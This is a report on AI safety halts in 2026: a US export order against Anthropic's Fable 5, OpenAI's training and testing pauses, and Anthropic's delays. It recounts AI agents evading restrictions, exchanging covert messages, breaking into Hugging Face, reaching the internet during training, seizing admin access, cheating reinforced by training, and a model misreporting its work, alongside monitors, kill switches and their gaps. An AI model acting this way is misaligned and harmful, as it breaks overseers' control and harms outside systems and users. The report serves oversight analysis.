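Anthropic could apply for a licence, and the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Anthropic had little prospect of an independent ruling, because the Act exempts most of the department's work under it from the federal rules on public consultation and from the chapter under which courts ordinarily review agencies' decisions. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises the government on fair procedure, said the same exemption in an earlier export law made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable", and recommended that Congress repeal that exemption.

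Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the lawsuit once access returned. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the question had been whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court ruled on that question, so the department can use the same legal theory again.

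On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also asked Lutnick which laws he had relied on (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Their twelve questions also covered what technical tests supported the order, whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether the department had first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily. They asked what criteria the department would use to lift the restriction and who would decide, and requested a reply by 26 June.

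At a House hearing in July reported by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. He denied that a phone call from Amazon had prompted the order and said the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risk. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in another part of the department. An assessment by CAISI would give the order a firmer basis than a competitor's complaint, but outsiders have not seen one and so cannot judge it.

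### The objection that no model could pass

Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to the standard it thought this order implied. It argued that a narrow way around a safeguard should not be enough reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, because probably no developer can yet make a model that resists every such attempt. It wrote that applying the standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

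A rule that any bypass of a model's safeguards justifies a recall would in effect ban new models, because every new model would fail it. But the department never stated such a rule, and it may have had a narrower one in mind. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards therefore block more dangerous capabilities than a weaker model's do, and a government could reasonably worry more about a gap in them.

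Anthropic says the gap exposed none of those special abilities, and that it reproduced the reported results with several older or weaker models, including some from competitors. Anthropic was testing its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. If Anthropic's results are correct, the order took very little capability away from attackers, since the other models stayed online.

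Anthropic has since begun to draft a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its criteria are how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. A government could publish a threshold on such a scale in advance. It would need to choose the threshold itself, because the companies drafting the scale sell the products that the government would take off the market.

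Without a published standard, outsiders also could not rule out a political motive. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that nobody had explained why the department singled out Anthropic. This evidence is circumstantial, and there is also some evidence against a political motive. In late June OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request, so officials were not concerned about only one company's powerful models. Outsiders could have compared the two cases if there had been a written test.

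### Allies and customers

The order surprised governments that had been negotiating for access. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union in early June, after weeks of talks, and the EU lost the offer days later. Politicians and other public figures in the UK, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the shutdown a "wake-up call", according to the Tom's Hardware article *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. At their summit in France, G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. The Grenada Chronicle quotes a European Commission spokesman as saying that any solution should not discriminate between partners.

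These governments took the order as a lesson about dependence on US models more than about safety. If the US government can switch off a model that a foreign hospital or bank relies on, other countries have a reason to build their own or buy elsewhere. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the restrictions helped AI development elsewhere, particularly in Asia, and that the most capable Chinese models can already do most of what Fable 5 does. If an emergency stop pushes users towards suppliers it doesn't cover, it becomes less effective each time a government uses it.

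Many business customers had built Fable 5 into their own software, sometimes through an intermediary, and had to find every tool that called it and switch to another model. Greenberg Traurig advised its clients to identify which foreign employees could reach a restricted model, even indirectly. This would be new work for most companies, which had never needed to know the nationality of everyone who used a chatbot.

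### What ended the suspension

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to the older Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. However, the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

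The 99% figure covers only one technique, and someone looking for another will not use the one Anthropic has already blocked. A low failure rate also does not stop someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anthropic replies that in the few remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic's monitoring might also catch a user who tried 100 times.

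CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that highly of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why they justified a shutdown, or why one more classifier was enough to end it. Lutnick said only that the bureau had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

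The government also obtained commitments about Anthropic's future conduct. Anthropic promised to:

- give designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the agencies can test both before a broad release;
- investigate serious bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, and tell the government about them;
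- provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security;
- work towards a voluntary testing and security standard for the whole industry.

Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), who saw Lutnick's final letter, report that he reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The terms that ended the suspension therefore bind Anthropic more tightly than the law did before it, while a rival that received no such letter had not made these commitments.

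### A fast power written for something else

Customers lost access less than five hours after the letter arrived. No international agreement or new statute could match that speed, which would matter a great deal in a real emergency. Compliance was also easy to check, at least from the outside, because every customer could see that the models were gone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of numbered machines. Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint in this case, but if the company had published the weights for anyone to download, Lutnick's letter could not have recalled them.

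Export controls are a poor way to pause AI development because they regulate who may receive a technology. The order left Anthropic free to train its next model, and Chatham House sees the same limit in any restriction imposed just before release. The order also cut off foreign cyber defenders and safety institutes, who were among those best placed to judge whether the danger was real.

The shutdown order's largest effect may be on agreements that are voluntary on paper. Ten days before the shutdown, Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before release and explicitly avoided a licensing system. At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. A developer that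 might lose its main product in an afternoon has good reason to share its models, but it still can't look up what a model must do to pass.

Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau publish the technical characteristics that make a model subject to export controls, which it could do under existing law by using its category for technologies it has not yet classified. Every developer would then know which models are covered. This would not settle whether remote access counts as an export, which is one reason Rozenshtein wants Congress to write both the standard and the procedure. Such a law could still let the government act within hours, but require it to give its evidence to the company, publish what it safely can, and defend the order before an independent body within days.

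## OpenAI's halts to training and testing in 2026

OpenAI's halts in 2026 were its own decisions, whereas the order against Fable 5 was imposed on a company from outside. The halts also covered work that the order did not, including training and testing. Most of them followed incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, got past their restrictions. The table lists seven halts, some of which overlapped. Astra was the model OpenAI was preparing to release that summer, and "Critical" is the top capability level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out its approach to safety.

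| What stopped | Trigger | What continued | Who decided | Stated condition for resuming | Resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a long-running model, before July | The model ignored instructions and evaded restrictions | Use of other models | OpenAI | New tests, further training, closer monitoring | In limited form, several weeks before 20 July |
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet-connected tools, July | The break-in at Hugging Face | Runs without such tools | OpenAI | A security check of each workload | Gradually, with no final date |
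| RL training on the latest models intended for deployment, summer | The break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Other research and product work | OpenAI | More secure research systems, wider monitoring | After two weeks, by 18 August |
| The largest planned RL run, summer | The same | Smaller training runs and tests | OpenAI | Tested safeguards, more evidence of alignment | 28 August |
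| Astra work that fell short of new security rules, August | Early evidence of Critical hacking ability | Astra work that met the rules | OpenAI, under its framework | A move to more secure systems | Piece by piece, with no final date |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models, 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | Security testing by AI agents | OpenAI | Stronger containment | 1 October |
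| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Worse results on alignment tests | Plans for more training on the same base model | OpenAI | Meeting its safety standards | Still held back on 18 November |

### Internal use of a long-running model

In the spring, OpenAI announced that a model it had built to work alone for very long periods had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff who used the model internally then saw failures that the company's tests had missed. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test using a public benchmark, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal chat service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions instead and uploaded the results to a public website.

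Staff quickly withdrew the upload, but others had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The pause therefore could not undo the model's mistake, although in this case the result was a harmless improvement in training a small language model.

OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. Before restoring access, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low in severity. Some readers may find that rating generous, because in one missed case the model had tried, without good reason, to get into other employees' computing jobs.

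OpenAI published this account on 20 July and reported no serious evasion since restoring access. The same day, its investigators linked agents from a separate evaluation to a break-in at another company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the July hacking test with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show its models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and, in most cases, from one another, but they found ways to exchange messages and then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198.

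The investigation gave OpenAI a reason to stop training as well as testing. Cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model involved, and training had reinforced some of the cheating. More training of the same kind could have made the problem worse.

OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, the day a security alert led it to investigate. Warning signs had reached the company much earlier, as its published timeline shows:

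| Event | Date in 2026 | Days before the tests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 12 May | 68 |
| An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | About 26 May | 54 |
| A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 27 June | 22 |
| Hacking tests resume after an outage and repairs | 7 July | 12 |
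| Agents regain access to the internet | 8 July | 11 |
| Agents first extract secrets from Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | 8 |
| Hugging Face discloses a break-in | 16 July | 3 |

The longest delays were between seeing a warning and understanding it. The staff who investigated the June alert traced it to the hacking tests and knew that agents were passing messages, but a week later the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the messages or why they mattered. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's automated monitoring also did not cover every run in which models used tools, because the company had focused on the uses it thought most dangerous.

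In June, the test had continued because staff were unsure. In August, OpenAI changed what happens in such cases. Its monitoring system is now meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

### The August halts

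After the break-in, OpenAI isolated the weights of the main model involved and stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then decided for each workload whether it could safely resume. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also disclosed the two-week halt to RL training, but did not give its dates. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said progress had accelerated and that the company had promised to intervene when capability outpaced its ability to ensure safety.

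The largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, while OpenAI used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued.

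The restrictions on Astra had a different origin. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, although the model had played no part in the break-in. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them;
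- given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also required stronger security for all Astra training and testing, and paused any workloads that did not meet the requirements. On 18 August, a significant number of these workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety research was due to move first.

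This was the closest OpenAI came in 2026 to carrying out an if-then commitment, because it acted on evidence of what a model could do before the model had caused harm. But its framework had promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level, and some Astra training continued throughout. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. There was therefore no period in which OpenAI had publicly declared a model Critical but had not yet declared it safe enough to release. To its credit, OpenAI had imposed the restrictions 25 days earlier, when it only suspected that Astra was Critical.

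OpenAI supported the decision with tests modelled on the July incident, which gave each model a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had taken part in the break-in, tried to do so in 56% of these tests when run without its usual safeguards. Astra never tried, and it refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

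OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after introducing its new safety and security requirements. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

### The eleven-day halt in September

Twenty-three days after that restart, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. By then, OpenAI had replaced the live internet in frontier training with an "offline world" of saved web pages. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI says a monitor, a second model that watches the one in training, caught the incident.

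OpenAI responded much faster than in July. Its statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), dates both the incident and the halt to 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which would mean a delay of 18 days. The later date is more likely because it comes from OpenAI.

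OpenAI then had teams of AI agents, running on its best hacking models, look for weaknesses in its research systems. At least some very capable models therefore kept using tools during the halt, since OpenAI needed them to test the repairs. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that its agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of the services it had left connected for purposes such as logging. OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

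OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after an 11-day halt, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It explained the restart publicly 22 days later, on 23 October. OpenAI is keeping its ban on live internet access in frontier training until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not specify the improvements.

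The September incident is evidence that the August repairs were incomplete, but also that the new monitoring worked, since OpenAI stopped this model before it caused anything close to the damage in July.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had launched earlier that month. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model had become less honest with users about what it had and had not done. She said it had also become more likely to go ahead with tasks without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI also said in the interview, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that this model was not among those it had paused on 20 September.

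OpenAI stopped only the release, and it hopes to use the same base model for more RL runs and later versions of GPT-6. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A model that misleads customers is a poor product as well as a safety risk, so this case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers liked.

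The decision also gave an advantage to Anthropic, whose newest model, Opus 5.5, was already on sale. thezvi proposed that Anthropic respond by releasing no new top-level models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company caught up. Neither company had promised a small conditional pause of this kind.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI wants future halts to depend less on someone noticing an incident. On 28 September it proposed that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets the full safety case as the eventual standard. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. Under this approach, the run stops if the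 developer cannot show that it is safe, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

The argument has three main parts, each with its own evidence:

- Training does not teach the model to misbehave. The developer checks its training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, using both AI agents and people, and tracks whether the model recognises when it is being tested. Automated graders must not see the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions there.
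- The model cannot escape. Teams repeatedly attack the research systems with versions of the model taken from the training run, and the developer keeps records that an agent cannot alter.
- If the model misbehaves, someone will notice in time. The monitor must catch a high proportion of known kinds of misconduct, and the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert before a deadline.

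*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, gives the fullest account of who judges the argument. A member of another team writes a dissenting report, looking for weaknesses in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

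Individual vetoes help most when the reviewers notice different things. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of finding a serious flaw, the chance that at least one would find it would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three relied on the same incomplete evidence, the second and third reviews would add little. The dissenting report should reduce that problem, although its writer also works for OpenAI. Under the plan, auditors get enough access to check the argument, and internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can also see it.

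OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The guidelines also cover only RL training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI extended the idea in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, which requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear whether the group will review any particular one.

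A strict safety case might have prevented the September incident. During the halt, OpenAI used agents to search its research systems for weaknesses, and they found many. A similar search before 28 August would probably have shown that the claim about containment was false. By October OpenAI had made such searches part of the safety cases it uses to approve frontier training.

### Control Room

A decision to stop also needs a reliable way to carry it out. On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off any research job from the models it uses. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes the steps:

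1. A research job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number, which links it to an approved safety case.
2. The job sends this number with every request for output from a model.
3. Before the model answers, the software that runs it asks Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, Control Room refuses, and the model produces nothing more for it.

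The researchers' own program may keep running, but it can no longer get output from the model, so OpenAI does not depend on each program to shut itself down correctly. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. This rule already applied to frontier research in November, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

The process takes up to 35 seconds because the system stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports that OpenAI wants to reduce this to zero, but most of the delay is likely to occur earlier. Under the August targets, an alert could take 30 minutes and the staff's review another 30, so a stop could take an hour and 35 seconds after monitoring detects the activity. A monitor that orders the stop itself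 could save most of the hour, but it might interrupt harmless work.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room, or figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have stopped work. Control Room also cannot reverse what an agent has already done. In July the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and obtained its passwords and keys, and cutting off the model afterwards would not have undone either.

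### Outside confirmation and cost

Outsiders confirmed much more about the July incident than about the halts that followed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew of its own role. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's main technical findings, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. In October, METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

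None of this work shows that training stopped when OpenAI says it did. Customers could see that Fable 5 was offline, but they cannot see an RL run in a private data centre. They have no dates to check for the two-week halt, and they learned of the October restart three weeks late. OpenAI has promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could confirm a future halt.

OpenAI has described the costs mostly in general terms. It said in August that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That expense continues after training resumes. Experts told Fortune that the investigation of the break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power, not including the value of the delayed research.

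The halts were also partial. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI was pausing some work, but that neither it nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. OpenAI argues that even these limited halts put it at a competitive disadvantage. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company says it had to decide to suspend training and evaluation without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

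## Anthropic's delays and the proposed waiting period for new models

Anthropic also halted some of its own work in the summer of 2026, after its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In the autumn it delayed more work, this time without an incident forcing it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

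| What stopped | Reason | What continued | Condition for resuming | Resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, summer | Models reached real systems during tests | Anthropic's own tests, after a brief halt | New safeguards | By 31 August |
| Higher-risk RL environments, summer | The same incidents | Other RL training | Better monitoring, and manual review of some environments | Mostly by 31 August |
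| Pretraining of the next model, November | Security of the weights, and alignment | Smaller-scale research | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | Planned for January 2027 |
| General release of new frontier models, autumn | Weak safeguards against misuse | Sale of models already released | Better detection of misuse | No date on 30 November |

### The summer halts

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet and outside systems in three hacking tests. It blamed a configuration error in a test environment that another company ran. Reuters reports that Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models for several weeks and had restarted them by 31 August. Gizmodo covered the same announcement in *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* but found no date in it for lifting the pause.

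Anthropic gave more detail in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its stock-market listing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the prospectus describes four models that reached real systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them, an early version of a model, was working on a task that had no solution. It found a stored password, used it to become an administrator of somebody else's system, changed settings and opened an individual's personal data. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they had also been stuck on tasks that may have been impossible. Anthropic says it found no evidence that its models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight.

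The incidents happened in tests, but Anthropic also paused training in its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier to monitor what models do there. If a model loses reward whenever the classifier flags something, it can learn to avoid detection. Anthropic says it modified the classifier to avoid encouraging this.

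By the end of August, most RL training had resumed. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that some high-risk environments would stay paused until staff had reviewed them by hand, and that others needed an updated classifier. These conditions are clearer than those OpenAI gave for most of its own halts, although only Anthropic could tell when it had met them.

### The delay to pretraining

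Amodei delayed pretraining by at least six weeks because he wanted stronger protection for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning a closer match between the model's behaviour and what people intend. He says that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. If he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January, he will extend it.

Anthropic had told investors about the delay in its October prospectus, five weeks before the news broke on 30 November. It wrote that it had chosen to put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, and gave the narrower reason of preventing the theft of its weights and intellectual property. It also warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", a passage quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

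Anthropic used the time to move staff and change its systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company first moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from RL, pretraining and the teams that run its models, to alignment, security and monitoring, and was then moving more than 100 others. It built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, began replacing outside software with its own, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number does not show how serious the issues were, and Amodei says it is typical of what companies across the industry find when they use AI to search for flaws.

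He calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Lifland instead estimates how much the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. His group's model gives a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The two estimates are compatible because Anthropic kept doing research during the delay, so it can begin pretraining in January with better methods than it would have had in November. The company may lose customers and market position while hardly changing how soon a more dangerous model arrives.

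### Models held back from users

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, it paused the releases because the safeguards could not yet reliably prevent misuse. Anthropic plans to resume releases when it gets better at detecting misuse, but it has not published the detection rate it would require.

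Anthropic still had recent models to sell during the hold. It had released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the hold. Still, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as describing "costly delays", and the company's finances make that plausible. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a hold lasting into the spring would noticeably reduce its income.

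Anthropic had already delayed a model for longer, with less publicity. In October Amodei wrote on X that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". So several times in 2026, Anthropic accepted a commercial cost that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not clearly require. Meanwhile its rivals kept releasing models, and Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

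### The September essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. First, AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the attack on Hugging Face alarmed him. He thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar motives might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

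METR, the AI safety organisation that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, later provided some evidence for the speed-up. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The estimate does not cover open-ended work such as choosing what to research, where the models have been weaker.

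Amodei proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors continuing access, close to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
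3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously how hard it is to confirm that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and METR began work there in October. The other two steps depend on governments. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the plan, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. In China, the state-run newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". That reading has some basis, because Amodei wants to combine any cooperation with restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace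 AI development*.

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei published the essay's second part, which outlines a federal law built on five principles.

1. Risk assessment. A company assesses alignment, monitoring and security whenever it begins to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and it publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test every frontier model.
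3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company must admit them, whether or not it has volunteered.
4. A speed limit. A developer waits for a fixed period before it uses a new model to make future models more capable.
5. Pacing the frontier. If a model reaches a certain capability threshold and its safety and security have not improved to match, its training or deployment stops.

The government would also be able to block a commercial release, a training run or internal use that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Earlier in 2026 Amodei had compared frontier models to aircraft and called for technical testing like the Federal Aviation Administration's. An aircraft regulator mostly protects people who fly, but Amodei now wants oversight to begin before there is a product, because a model that helps with research inside a company can do harm without being sold.

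Such a law would also let the government stop Anthropic from training a successor to Fable 5, which the export-control order of June did not do. Amodei also wants officials to follow a defined administrative procedure to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic made a similar complaint in June. Lifland supports the power to block but expects the disputes to continue. Nobody can yet measure a model's risk well enough to make the decision routine, and a good procedure would only ensure that officials give reasons and that a company can answer them.

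Amodei wants the law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. A company that complied could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

### His case against a full pause

Of the three reasons Amodei gives for rejecting a general halt, only the worry about authoritarian states depends on what China does. If China verifiably stopped too, that worry would largely disappear, but his other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, would still count against a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore asks him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build the technology safely, or of how it would find out that it couldn't.

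Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI. Extra time is valuable only if researchers can use it, and he thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have wasted it. Models could hardly deceive anyone or act in the world then, so studying them for alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models cheat and evade restrictions, and he believes one or two extra years of work on them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

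This explains why a slowdown makes more sense now than it did then, but not why the work shouldn't stop altogether for a while. A pause on training new models would leave the current ones available for study. Amodei's case for pacing over a pause therefore depends on his other reasons, above all his claim that a moderate slowdown gives safety researchers enough time, which Lifland disputes.

### How the waiting period works

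Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a range of activities, from routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, which Anthropic has given its models for years, to the full form, with no human involved. He wants the law to distinguish between these through a waiting period. A developer could automate as much research as it liked, but could not immediately use a new and much more capable model to do it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

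Anthropic is already testing a short version of the proposed waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. They may use it for alignment, security and other safety work from the first day, and they may still use older models for any work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

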